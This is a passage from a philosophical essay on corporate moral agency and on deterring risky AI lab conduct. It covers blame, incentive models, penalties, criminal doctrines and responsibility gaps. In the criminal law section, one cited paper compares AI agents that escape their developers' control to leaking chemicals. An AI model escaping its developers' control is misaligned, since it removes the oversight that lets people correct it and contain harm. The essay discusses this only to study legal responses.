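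However, the possibility of refusal does not prove as much as Velasquez needs. A man who pays someone to burn down a shop is to blame for the fire, even though the arsonist could have refused. So one agent can be responsible for what another freely does. Velasquez could respond that the man at least formed the intention in his own mind and used his own body to make the payment. But if companies can have intentions, it is hard to see why the payment has to come from the agent's own hand. The real disagreement is therefore about whether a company's intentions are its own, which Hess addresses with an account of the company's point of view.

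Her account is much more convincing for a large company than for a small one. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm's *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons* mentions Masterpiece Cakeshop, a Colorado bakery that refused to sell wedding cakes to same-sex couples and whose case reached the US Supreme Court. People seem to have been angry mostly at the owner, Jack Phillips, which was reasonable because the bakery's decisions were almost entirely his.

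### Guilty managers and innocent cleaners

List argues that a group's responsibility does not replace that of its members, so blaming Acme for the river does not excuse its managers. He distinguishes three kinds of role that can make individuals responsible if they play them knowingly and voluntarily. Managers and other officials carry out the company's decisions, directors and owners authorise them, and founders or policy makers design the organisation. An Acme director who approved the line knowing that safety measures were missing is just as much to blame whether or not Acme is too.

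The objection is stronger as a prediction about what people will do. A prosecutor who can get a large fine from the company may well lose interest in its managers. But that is a reason to pursue both, and it doesn't affect whether the company is at fault. Also, if Patricia Werhane and French are right, blaming only the managers will sometimes leave out part of the wrong. They held that a company's responsibility sometimes cannot be redistributed to individuals even in principle, a thesis that Garrett (1989) calls "unredistributable corporate moral responsibility".

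Punishing a company may also hurt innocent people. A heavy fine on Acme could put a cleaner out of work and reduce the income of a pensioner who holds its shares through a fund, although neither had anything to do with the river. This is a serious objection to some penalties but a much weaker one to blame, because judging that Acme did wrong takes nothing from the cleaner. Similarly, when a father goes to prison, his children suffer, and a court may have good reason to shorten his sentence for their sake, but their suffering doesn't make him innocent. List mentions restricting a company's operating permits as an alternative to fines. An order to stop the polluting line until it is safe might harm bystanders less than a fine large enough to close the plant, though this will depend on the company.

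### A company that feels nothing

Many philosophers accept that companies have aims and make choices but doubt that companies can deserve blame, because companies have no feelings. Björnsson and Hess take two versions of this worry from the philosopher Paul Russell. The first is that feelings such as guilt motivate people to put things right without first calculating whether they will benefit. The second is that such feelings make people notice what matters morally when other things compete for their attention. An agent without these feelings might know it had done wrong and be unmoved. The legal scholar Joel Bakan has argued that many existing companies fit the profile of a psychopath.

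According to Morrison and colleagues, Amy Sepinwall holds that people blame others to make them feel guilty, since the discomfort of guilt leads them to change. A company cannot feel this discomfort, so she concludes that it is not an appropriate target for blame even if it is a moral agent. In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, Shoemaker (2019) holds that a company can be blameworthy and can have a functional counterpart of guilt. But angry blame demands remorse, which he defines as a painful acknowledgement of what one did, seen from the victim's perspective. He believes remorse has no counterpart in something that cannot feel, so companies can deserve blame without being fit targets for anger.

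Björnsson and Hess answer such objections by asking what guilt does. A person who feels guilty believes she is responsible for something bad, and her attention keeps returning to it. She regrets it, accepts criticism, compensates the victim and tries to change, and she does at least some of this for its own sake. They argue that if a company can do everything on this list that moral agency requires, it does not matter whether the company feels anything. They call the company's version of this state a "moral equivalent" of guilt.

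They then imagine that a competitor accuses Acme of polluting the river, and there is a public outcry. Acme investigates, and its board votes unanimously to accept that the company is responsible. It reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to causes connected with the river and starts the expensive work of assessing the damage. Employees become more careful about the environment, many of them without thinking about it, and after a while this becomes normal at Acme. All of this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false.

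Paying compensation could also be good public relations. Björnsson and Hess reply that Acme may pay simply because its policy is that a company responsible for harm does so, even at some cost. The policy may have begun as a way of protecting Acme's image, but human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful, and people who feel guilty today are not being strategic. This reply seems right, but the example is not ideal because Acme acts only after the outcry, when a company that cared only about its reputation would do much the same. A leak that only Acme knew about would be a better test.

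Björnsson and Hess also answer those who think that guilt has to hurt. When Acme changes its values, the new ones conflict with old habits and commitments, and the company is motivated to avoid this disruptive internal conflict. They think that this can satisfy the demand for punishment as well as pain can. I can easily imagine a victim being dissatisfied with this, since replacing accounting software also causes disruption that a company would rather avoid.

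Leffler compares companies to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like people but have no experiences. He argues that any agent with a psychology like ours has a claim to moral concern, which includes respect for its autonomy, some weight for its welfare and protection from excessive punishment. Companies do not seem to have these claims. Hardly anyone thinks they should vote. He imagines a president settling a wage dispute in which a 5% rise would satisfy the workers' desires exactly as much as refusing it would satisfy the companies' desires, with no other important consequences. Leffler thinks the president should obviously side with the workers. A government may also break up or close a coal company that pollutes more than its share and spreads misinformation about the climate, but it would be monstrous to mutilate or kill a person for doing the same. Leffler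 concludes that companies are not agents like us, and that the best explanation is that they have no experiences and only mimic having minds.

Even if all of this is correct, companies might still deserve blame. Leffler says his argument has little bearing on whether they are moral agents, because it concerns what we owe to companies. A company could have a duty to keep a river clean even if we have no duty to give it a vote. He allows that companies could have functional versions of the abilities that make blame appropriate, though he thinks actual companies may well lack them. In that case he recommends "bluffing", which means blaming a company even though it does not strictly deserve it, much as a parent scolds a small child, because this may improve its behaviour.

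Björnsson and Hess challenge sceptics to say what feeling would add once a company has all the right functions. LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, bases an answer on a real apology. James Murphy was one of several hundred American prisoners of war whom Mitsubishi forced to work in a copper mine in 1944 and 1945. The prisoners had heat for only two hours a day, and many died of pneumonia. When the Japanese ambassador offered a general apology to prisoners of war and others in 2009, Murphy and many other former prisoners turned their backs and left. In 2015, seven Mitsubishi representatives met him privately in Los Angeles, described what the company had done, and bowed. Murphy said afterwards that he had not expected so much feeling.

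LeBar thinks the feeling was part of what made the apology succeed, and that no policy or press statement could have replaced it. The executives had not been at Mitsubishi during the war, so as private individuals they had nothing to apologise for. Building on a suggestion of French's, LeBar proposes that a company's decision structure can authorise certain people to feel on its behalf, much as it authorises others to sign contracts. Their remorse then counts as the company's, so the need for feeling need not rule out companies as moral agents.

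This description of the meeting is attractive, but it may apply more to what victims need from an apology than to what an agent needs to do wrong. If Mitsubishi was an agent at all, it wronged Murphy in 1944, before anyone had authorised any remorse. LeBar's case is a good reason to think that a company needs human beings to make amends properly, but a weaker reason to think that a company without such representatives could not be to blame.

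### Being able to answer

Morrison and colleagues begin with public anger at United Airlines. In April 2017, David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured when he was dragged off a United flight. The airline at first tried to blame him. The next day, Twitter users mentioned United 1.2 million times, 11 times as many as on the day two weeks earlier when it barred two girls from a flight for wearing leggings. Interactions on its Facebook page rose from about 700 a day to 135,000. Morrison and colleagues find it most striking that United's denial of responsibility made people so angry, which suggests that people expected the company itself to take responsibility.

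People who are angry at a company may not have the company itself in mind. Björnsson and Hess cite experiments by Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010), which found that people are somewhat willing to attribute even feelings to companies, with large differences between cultures. Later work by Phelan and colleagues (2013) suggests that people who attribute feelings to a company may be talking about some of its employees. If so, some of the anger at United was probably anger at its staff. Morrison and colleagues accept that people may often speak this way, but their account requires only that it is possible and meaningful to be indignant at a company itself.

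They build on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who understands morality in terms of the claims that people have the authority to make on one another. On this *relational* account, a company is a moral agent if it meets three conditions. The first is that others can feel attitudes such as resentment and indignation towards it. The second is that they can start a dialogue with it by expressing those attitudes. The third is that it can acknowledge their moral authority. This means that it gives weight to a complaint because of who is making it, considers its own conduct from that person's point of view, and then either justifies itself or makes amends.

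To start a dialogue with a company, people need a channel, such as a complaints form, social media or the courts. Everyone with a claim on the company must be able to use at least one channel, in person or through a representative, and the company must have a procedure for considering what comes in. Employing someone to read the comments on Twitter is not enough if that person has no duty to pass them on to the people who run the company. A government that silences the press or blocks social media therefore makes the companies in its territory less able to be moral agents.

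This is a useful account of how companies can become more responsible, but it has some odd results as a definition of moral agency. Morrison and colleagues accept that, on their view, a secret society with a constitution, a purpose and a procedure for making decisions is not a moral agent, because nobody outside can resent it or talk to it. Yet if such a society poisoned a well and the villagers found out ten years later, they would surely blame it for what it did while it was secret. Being open to complaint seems to matter more for whether others can hold an agent to account than for whether it is to blame.

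The requirement to acknowledge other people's authority is more persuasive. Morrison and colleagues imagine ImpactCo, a charity that runs good schools in poor countries and whose culture puts the charity's survival above everything else. It discovers that a staff member has sexually abused children at one of the schools. It weighs justice for the children against the donations it would lose, judges that the truth is unlikely to come out, and covers up the crime. ImpactCo can reason, choose between goals and stick to its decisions, so it meets many accounts' conditions for corporate agency. But it considers the children's claims only for their effect on its mission.

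The account also suggests a reply to Sepinwall and Shoemaker, since a company could give weight to the children's claims without feeling anything. Shoemaker worries that nobody could be sure an unfeeling company was sincere. Morrison and colleagues answer that nobody has direct access to another person's mind either, so people must judge both by credible signals, such as costly amends and lasting changes in conduct.

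Such signals are often hard to read. When a company defends everything it does by pointing to its profits, Morrison and colleagues see two possible explanations. The company may be unable to recognise anyone's moral authority, in which case it is not a moral agent and does not deserve blame. Or it may be able to do so and choose not to, in which case it is acting immorally. They think the best way to tell is to watch the company's day-to-day operations, but this is slow and expensive, and outsiders can rarely do it.

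## The case for treating companies only as targets of incentives

A regulator who wants a company to stop polluting a river may not care whether the company cannot recognise other people's moral claims or simply ignores them, because a large enough fine should stop it either way. The incentive view starts from this reasoning but also claims that companies do not deserve blame at all, and that appealing to their consciences distracts people from setting the right penalties.

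### A firm made of contracts

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling proposed a theory of the firm that fits this view. In 1976 they defined the firm as a "legal fiction" that serves as a nexus for contracts between individuals (Gindis, 2020, *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*). The law lets an organisation sign contracts as if it were a person, but on their account it consists only of managers, workers, lenders and shareholders who have made agreements with one another. They thought it "seriously misleading" to ask whether a firm has a social responsibility, because "the firm is not an individual."

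Michael Jensen and William Meckling began "Theory of the Firm" (1976) as an attempt to restate in economic terms Milton Friedman's argument that executives work for the stockholders. But they came to doubt that firms maximise profits, because the people in a firm have conflicting interests. For example, a manager who owns a tenth of the shares bears only a tenth of the cost of an extravagant office.

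This problem affects penalties as well as blame. If only individuals act, a fine can change what a lab does only by changing what somebody at the lab stands to gain or lose. An executive who collects a bonus when a model is released and leaves before the fine arrives has no reason to fear it. Anyone who expects the lab to respond to fines as a single calculating agent already partly accepts List's view that it is one.

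### The bad man and the price of an offence

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that anyone who wants to know only the law should look at it as a "bad man" does. This man does not care about his neighbours' ethical rules, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. To him, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does certain things. He sees almost no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount, and he thinks a duty to keep a contract means only that he must pay damages if he breaks it.

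Holmes offered the bad man's perspective as a way of studying law and expressly denied that it was cynical. He called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life". Luban's *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* (1997) argues that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate the conclusions he meant to establish. The incentive view goes further than Holmes did, because it holds that every company is a bad man. A legislator can sensibly write rules that would restrain a bad man without believing that everyone is one.

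The economist Gary Becker turned the bad man's outlook into a theory of how much to punish. His essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), first published in 1968, argues that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources elsewhere. Offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Punishment works like a price that only convicted offenders have to pay. Since enforcement is expensive, Becker asks how many offences a society should permit, a question that would sound odd to someone who thinks of crimes only as wrongs.

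### The attack on corporate conscience

None of this rules out that some companies also respond to moral reasons, but Matthew Lampert argues in *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* that no company does. He thinks corporate social responsibility, the idea that companies have duties to society beyond making profits, has achieved so little because it treats companies as moral agents.

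Lampert accepts that a company may be an intentional agent, but points out that a chess computer is also one. A company's founders can make its judgements consistent by choosing suitable procedures, but he denies that they can make it moral in the same way. A robot with built-in moral rules would be pleasant to be around, but it would not be regulating its own conduct.

He also draws on the philosopher John Ladd, who argued in 1970 that a formal organisation excludes from its decisions whatever is irrelevant to its goals. Moral claims can affect those decisions only after someone turns them into pressure, such as a law or a public outcry. Some defenders of corporate responsibility answer that good conduct is profitable. But this gives a company no reason to behave well when bad conduct is more profitable, which is when such a reason is most needed.

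Lampert would rather change the law so that voters decide what companies must do in return for their legal privileges. Governments once granted corporate charters on condition that the company served the public good, and could revoke them if it did not. He suggests, without claiming to prove it, that people began appealing to the conscience of companies as this control disappeared.

The comparison of a company to a robot is weak, because the people who carry out a company's procedures can notice that a rule is doing harm and get it changed. Ladd would answer that officials who are good at their jobs set such concerns aside at work. That is often true, but a company can make raising them part of somebody's job.

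### What it takes to stop a risky step

The dispute is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose a lab is considering a risky step, such as releasing a model before it has finished the safety tests. Let *g* be what the lab gains and *h* the expected harm, meaning the damage multiplied by its probability. The lab itself bears a share *s* of the harm, for example through lost customers, and other people bear the rest. Let *m* be the weight the lab gives to harm to others, from 0 if it ignores them to 1 if it counts their losses like its own. Finally, *p* is the probability that it has to pay a penalty, and *F* is the size of the penalty. The lab takes the step when

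*g* > *s·h* + *m*·(1 − *s*)·*h* + *p·F*

Suppose the step earns the lab 10 million dollars and causes 40 million in expected harm, of which the lab bears one tenth. The world as a whole loses 30 million. But the lab's share of the harm is only 4 million, so it comes out 6 million ahead if it ignores everyone else and expects no penalty. The table gives the penalty needed to deter the lab, in millions of dollars.

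| Weight on harm to others (*m*) | Harm to others, as the lab counts it | Expected penalty needed (*p·F*) | Penalty if the regulator catches one violation in ten (*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| 1/12 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| 1/6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A weight of one sixth is low. A lab with that weight would let strangers lose almost six dollars to gain one for itself, yet it needs no penalty in this case. But if a competitor's launch raised the gain to 16 million, the lab would need an expected penalty of 6 million, the same as the selfish lab needed before.

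Concern for others also depends on a correct estimate of the harm. If the lab with a weight of one sixth believes that the expected harm is only 20 million, it counts 2 million for itself and 3 million for others, and skips the tests. An expected penalty of 6 million for skipping them would raise the total to 11 million and still stop it. This is an advantage of penalties, particularly in a field where nobody is good at estimating harm.

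The inequality does not settle whether a lab is a moral agent. The weight *m* could be positive because the lab's staff would resign over a reckless release, or because its founders wrote safety into its charter, and a defender of the incentive view can accept either explanation. A moral agent might also refuse to accept some harms for any amount of profit, which no fixed value of *m* can represent.

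### Where penalties run out

A penalty deters only if the lab can pay it. Suppose the selfish lab has assets of $50 million. A court can order it to pay $60 million, but the lab can lose only what it has, so its expected penalty is at most $5 million and it still gains $1 million by taking the step. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. The economist Steven Shavell showed that injurers who cannot pay in full ignore any liability beyond their assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes his result in discussing companies that sell AI legal services, many of which are young and short of funds.

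One remedy is compulsory insurance. An insurer that expects to pay out 60 million in one case out of ten will charge at least 6 million, which the lab must pay before any harm occurs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on the most advanced AI, explains that the insurance must be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against liabilities it will never pay. It cites strong evidence from environmental law that companies behave as Shavell predicted, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. But the premium deters the risky step only if the insurer can tell whether the lab has taken it, and the insurer can also run out of money.

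Larger penalties are a difficult way to make up for low detection. If the regulator catches one violation in a hundred, the selfish lab's penalty has to be 600 million dollars, and if it catches one in a thousand, 6 billion. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish those few enormously, since police and courts cost money and a fine only transfers it. But he also reports that experienced judges commonly believe the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. A larger penalty is also more likely to exceed what the company owns.

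People also learn from not being caught. *Breaking bad* (Hakimov and Kajackaite, 2022) reports an online experiment in which participants repeatedly had a chance to misreport something for gain. They cheated little when the experimenters asked for honesty and promised not to check, and little when the experimenters did check. When participants did not know whether anyone was checking, those who went unchecked for some rounds began to cheat significantly more, and ended up with the highest rate of all. An inspectorate that rarely inspects may therefore lead to more cheating than a request for honesty with no inspections. But the participants were individuals, and unlike them, a lab can avoid keeping the records that would reveal a violation.

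The worst case is a harm that removes whoever would punish the lab. If a model helped someone cause a disaster that closed the courts, *p* would be zero whatever penalty the law set. The lab's managers would also suffer, but their losses would be a tiny share of the total, so *s* would be close to zero. Only *m* would restrain the lab, unless the law penalised the risky step itself while the courts were still open. Inspections and licences do this, and they don't require proof that a particular release caused a particular harm.

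The evidence on actual companies also favours this kind of supervision over punishment alone. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. Of the government measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and even that result varied with the type of study. New laws and punitive sanctions had no significant deterrent effect, while combinations of measures deterred offending consistently. Inspections are also incentives, so these findings do not refute the incentive view, but they count against relying on adjustments to *F* to get the right behaviour.

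### When a fine becomes a price

All these calculations assume that a penalty doesn't change *m*. A fine can do more harm than good if it makes the lab care less about other people. For example, the lab with a weight of one sixth needs no penalty. If a new fine added an expected cost of 3 million dollars but also reduced the weight to zero, the lab's total costs would fall from 10 million to 7 million, and it would take the step.

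The best-known evidence that fines can backfire comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late arrivals for four weeks in 1998. Six randomly chosen centres then fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected at least ten minutes late, and dropped the fine twelve weeks later. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

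| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. The popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini first offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The parents' contract did not specify what would happen if they were late, so they may have feared a serious penalty, such as the centre expelling their child. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. On this account, the parents were Holmes's bad men all along, and the fine only corrected their predictions. Similarly, a small fixed fine for skipping safety tests could reassure a selfish lab that had feared losing its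 licence.

A laboratory experiment separates these explanations better. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a tedious job. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. One group faced no charge for this, another a low charge, and a third a charge in proportion to the extra work. The partner received the money. Average performance was the same in all three groups because the charge made selfish people more reliable and considerate people less so. When the money went to the experimenter instead, the considerate people became more likely to do the work.

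This last result is hard to explain if a fine is only a cost, because the bad man should not care who receives his money. Considerate people seem to have treated a payment to the partner as compensation that settled the matter, and a payment to a third party as punishment for doing wrong. Blame may work in a similar way, because people who blame an offender are telling him that paying does not make the act acceptable.

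A French town fined parents without any such damage. In January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine began charging parents who were late to collect their children from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents first, and it justified the charge by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, not by its financial cost. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort. Because the town combined all these measures, it is unclear from the figures whether the moral message or the tougher penalty reduced lateness.

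So fines sometimes displace moral motives, but mostly in people who have them, and the effect depends on how the authorities present the fine. None of these studies involved a company. A similar effect in a lab would probably work through its staff. An engineer who would refuse to break a prohibition might leave the decision to the finance department if everyone regarded the fine as a fee. If a lab's staff have no such scruples, a fine has no moral motive to displace, and the simple advice to raise the penalty still applies.

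### How criminal law combines blame and deterrence

Many countries prosecute companies for crimes. A supporter of the incentive view might not expect this, because a criminal conviction is the most formal kind of blame a society has. The doctrines these countries use combine the incentive view with the view that companies can be moral agents.

Under *vicarious liability*, a company is legally responsible for what its employees do. In American federal law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this rule in 1909, in a case about a railway's illegal rebates. The prosecutor does not have to show any fault in the company's policies, and the company can be guilty even if it had forbidden the conduct. The rule is a crude way to judge blame, but it makes sense as an incentive for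 companies to supervise their employees.

Some courts have also accepted the doctrine of *collective knowledge*. In 1987, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. If one clerk knew about a withdrawal and another knew the reporting rule, the bank counted as knowing both. The case only loosely resembles that of the release board that reaches a verdict none of its members holds, because the board had a procedure for combining its members' answers, while the clerks may never have spoken to each other. The better argument for the doctrine is about incentives, since without it a company could protect itself by keeping each employee ignorant of what the others know.

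*Organisational fault* comes closest to blaming the company itself. Australia's federal Criminal Code lets prosecutors prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Under a 2007 British act, an organisation commits corporate manslaughter if it manages or organises its activities in a way that causes a death and grossly breaches a duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach. Under both laws, a court has to examine how the company makes decisions, much as one would to find out whether it could judge its options morally and control what it did.

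The opposite approach is to drop the requirement of fault. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) presents an argument for strict-liability offences for developers whose AI agents endanger whole societies or economies. It compares AI agents that escape their developers' control to chemicals that leak into a river. British courts can convict a company for such a leak without proof of a guilty mind. A similar offence for AI developers would spare prosecutors the difficult task of proving what a lab knew or intended. But a conviction would reveal little about whether the lab had behaved badly, and if careful labs were often convicted, the public might stop seeing conviction as shameful.

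Whatever legal doctrine is used to convict a company, the sentence is usually a fine. In *Granite Construction*, a 1983 case that Lampert discusses, a Californian court held that prosecutors could charge a company with manslaughter, although the only available penalty was a fine. The judge admitted that this penalty was inadequate but left the problem to the legislature, adding that the company also had its reputation to defend. Salviato (2024), in *Who is responsible for corporate wrongdoing?*, observes that many cases end in a fine or a non-prosecution agreement that only requires the company to change its structure. The bad man would treat either outcome as an expense.

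### Blame as a tool

Holmes wondered whether it would be a gain to remove every word of moral significance from the law. Some philosophers who also deny that companies are moral agents would keep these words because they are useful. Salviato argues that companies lack the autonomy that moral responsibility requires, but that we may treat them as if they were responsible when doing so is socially useful. Leffler similarly advises bluffing.

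This kind of blame can change two terms in the inequality, whether or not the lab itself deserves it. Public anger can raise *F* by driving away customers and recruits, and it can raise *m* if the lab's staff take the criticism to heart and change how the lab makes decisions.

Lampert attacks an early version of the idea. Rita Manning argued in 1984 that we need not show that a company is a person before blaming it. Lampert takes her reason to be that a company has no moral rights that unfair blame could violate. He replies that hurricanes have no such rights either, so by this reasoning it would be fair to blame them for the damage they do. His reply works against that argument, but Manning also held that the purpose of blame is to change behaviour, and companies often respond to blame, while hurricanes cannot.

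The more serious charge is that blame of this sort is not really blame. Salviato concedes that it "may not qualify as moral blame". Ordinary blame depends on what someone did, but blame used as a tool depends only on its results. Suppose an inquiry found that a lab had taken every reasonable precaution. On the instrumental view, there would still be a reason to condemn the lab if doing so would frighten other labs into being more careful. There would be no reason to condemn a guilty lab that had closed if nobody else would learn from the example. A defender can reply that a general practice of blaming only careless labs would deter better than blaming whichever lab is convenient, because labs would then know how to avoid blame. This is plausible, and it brings instrumental blame much closer to ordinary blame, but a lab's innocence would still matter only for its effect on other labs.

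A lab's staff are likely to take an accusation seriously if they think their critics believe it. If the critics explain that the lab did nothing morally wrong, and that they use the word "blame" because it tends to improve behaviour, the staff can treat the accusation as another pressure to manage, perhaps by hiring a better public relations firm. This use of blame therefore works best when its supporters don't disclose it, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants labs to be honest with the public.

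Salviato also thinks that moral responsibility belongs to individuals, both those who took a direct part in the wrong and those who designed or maintained the structure that led to it. But he finds cases in large companies where many people contributed without knowing what they were contributing to.

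## How a harm can leave nobody to blame

On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and nearly two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, and one commentator described the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. But the courts could not find anyone, in the company or on the ship, whose fault seemed to match the harm. List, who takes the case from Pettit, uses it as an example of a *responsibility gap*, a harm that seems to warrant blame even though no individual deserves any, or enough, of it.

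A hurricane can kill just as many people without leaving a responsibility gap, because nobody thinks blame is due. List adopts the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition: a gap occurs when something that can act but is not a moral agent does harm, nobody else is fully responsible for that harm, and a human who did the same thing would have been fully responsible. If the ferry company was a moral agent, it would be to blame, and there would be no gap.

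This makes gaps attractive to defenders of corporate responsibility, but they can easily overstate what a gap proves. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, object that a bad event does not create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must bear. List partly agrees. He says we cannot conclude that something is responsible just because blaming it would close a gap; we must first show that it is the right sort of thing to blame.

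### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Suppose an engineer at an AI lab drops a safety test because another team's test covers the same danger, and the other team drops its test for the same reason. Neither knows what the other has done. Both decisions are reasonable, but together they cause harm because the lab releases the model without either test.

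Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees have tried to say more exactly when this leaves nobody responsible. According to the survey *Responsibility Gaps*, they hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she can plan and tell right from wrong, her action helped to cause the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. A *responsibility void* is an outcome for which nobody meets all three conditions. They distinguish causal, epistemic and normative voids, depending on which condition fails. The lab's missing tests are closest to an epistemic void, because each engineer's decision mattered but neither could reasonably have known that it did.

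Voids like this one often shrink when an investigator asks who organised the work. Somebody at the lab should have kept a list of the tests and checked it before the release. If that person was careless, she deserves blame, and if the lab never gave anyone the job, the managers who run its testing may deserve it. The void remains only if they too had good reasons for what they did. In most cases philosophers discuss, including the ferry, some individuals are responsible for something. Their combined blame may still seem too small for the harm, and this is a more common complaint than that nobody is to blame.

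Voting can also leave nobody to blame. In a standard example, a release board votes separately on whether a model meets each requirement, and the majority votes add up to approval even though no member thinks the model is fit for release. Each member can point to a requirement that she voted was not met.

### Five votes for a harmful release

Suppose a five-member board decides by simple majority, and all five members vote to release a model they know to be dangerous. The model then hurts people. No single member's vote made a difference, because the release would still have passed four to one if she had voted against it. If blame requires having made a difference, no member is to blame for the harm.

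*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) replaces this all-or-nothing test with degrees of responsibility. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that person did. On the unanimous board, two other members would have to switch, making the vote 3–2, before one member's switch could stop the release. So *N* is 2, and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

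| Vote on release | Other votes that must switch first | Degree for each member who voted yes | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| 4–1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3–2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The sums differ, so the degrees are not shares of a fixed total. This fits the point that a harm doesn't come with a set amount of responsibility to distribute. But reading the degrees as degrees of blame has an awkward consequence. If the vote is about to go 4–1 and one of the majority persuades the dissenter to join them, the persuader's own degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although she has surely behaved worse.

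*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But Chockler and Halpern do not offer it as a complete account of moral responsibility, and deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives they had. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) points out that the measure also omits utility, meaning how good or bad the possible outcomes are.

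Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected her action to have, given what she knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

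The same calculation works for a board that votes by secret ballot. Suppose a member votes yes, thinking that each of her four colleagues is equally likely to vote either way. The chance that exactly two of them vote yes, which would make her vote decisive, is 6/16. The chance of three is 4/16 and the chance of four is 1/16. Her degree of blame is therefore 6/16 × 1 + 4/16 × 1/2 + 1/16 × 1/3, or about 0.52. If she is certain that all the others will vote yes, it is only 1/3, so a member who expects the worst of her colleagues gets less blame for the same vote.

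A simpler response is that each member deserves blame for knowingly voting for something dangerous when she could have voted against it, whatever the others did. If all ten marksmen had live bullets and hit an innocent prisoner, hardly anyone would accept that none of them was to blame because the other nine shots would have killed him anyway. So a unanimous vote doesn't create a gap by itself. A gap requires members who did nothing seriously wrong, like the two engineers.

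### Who could have stopped it

Four papers from 2025 use a stricter test. An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. The test comes from the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, which Harry Frankfurt stated in 1969 in order to argue against it. By this test, no member of a five-person board that votes by secret ballot is ever responsible for a release. Even when the vote is 3–2, a member who voted yes could not have guaranteed a different result by voting no, because that also required two others to vote no.

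One remedy is to make people act in turn, each knowing what the others have done. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates this with a dance team that must send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles dress without consulting each other and turn up in red, white and blue. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible when the organisers disqualify the team. If Ann dresses first, each of the men can match her, and both are responsible if neither does. If she dresses last, she alone is responsible for a mismatch, because she could have matched either man.

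Jiang and Naumov use "diffusion of responsibility" for cases where two or more agents are responsible for the same bad outcome, because each can then blame the other. (Psychologists use the phrase for people's tendency to do less when others in a group could act.) Having people act in order can close a gap in responsibility, but it can also create this overlap, as it does when Ann dresses first, or fail to close the gap. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor can do nothing, and the board could not have saved the prisoner alone because the governor might have refused. If the prisoner was innocent, neither is responsible for the execution by this test, and the gap would remain if the governor decided first.

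Jiang and Naumov's main results concern how hard it is to check a procedure for these faults when a logical formula describes the procedure and each agent acts once, in a fixed order. Checking that it never makes two agents responsible is Π₂-complete, and checking that it never leaves a gap is Π₃-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that no efficient method exists for problems this hard, and that Π₃-complete problems are harder than Π₂-complete ones. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither fault is only Π₂-complete, which would make it easier than checking for gaps alone. A large organisation with complicated rules therefore probably has no quick general way to test whether a harm could leave nobody responsible.

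### Responsibility for the gap itself

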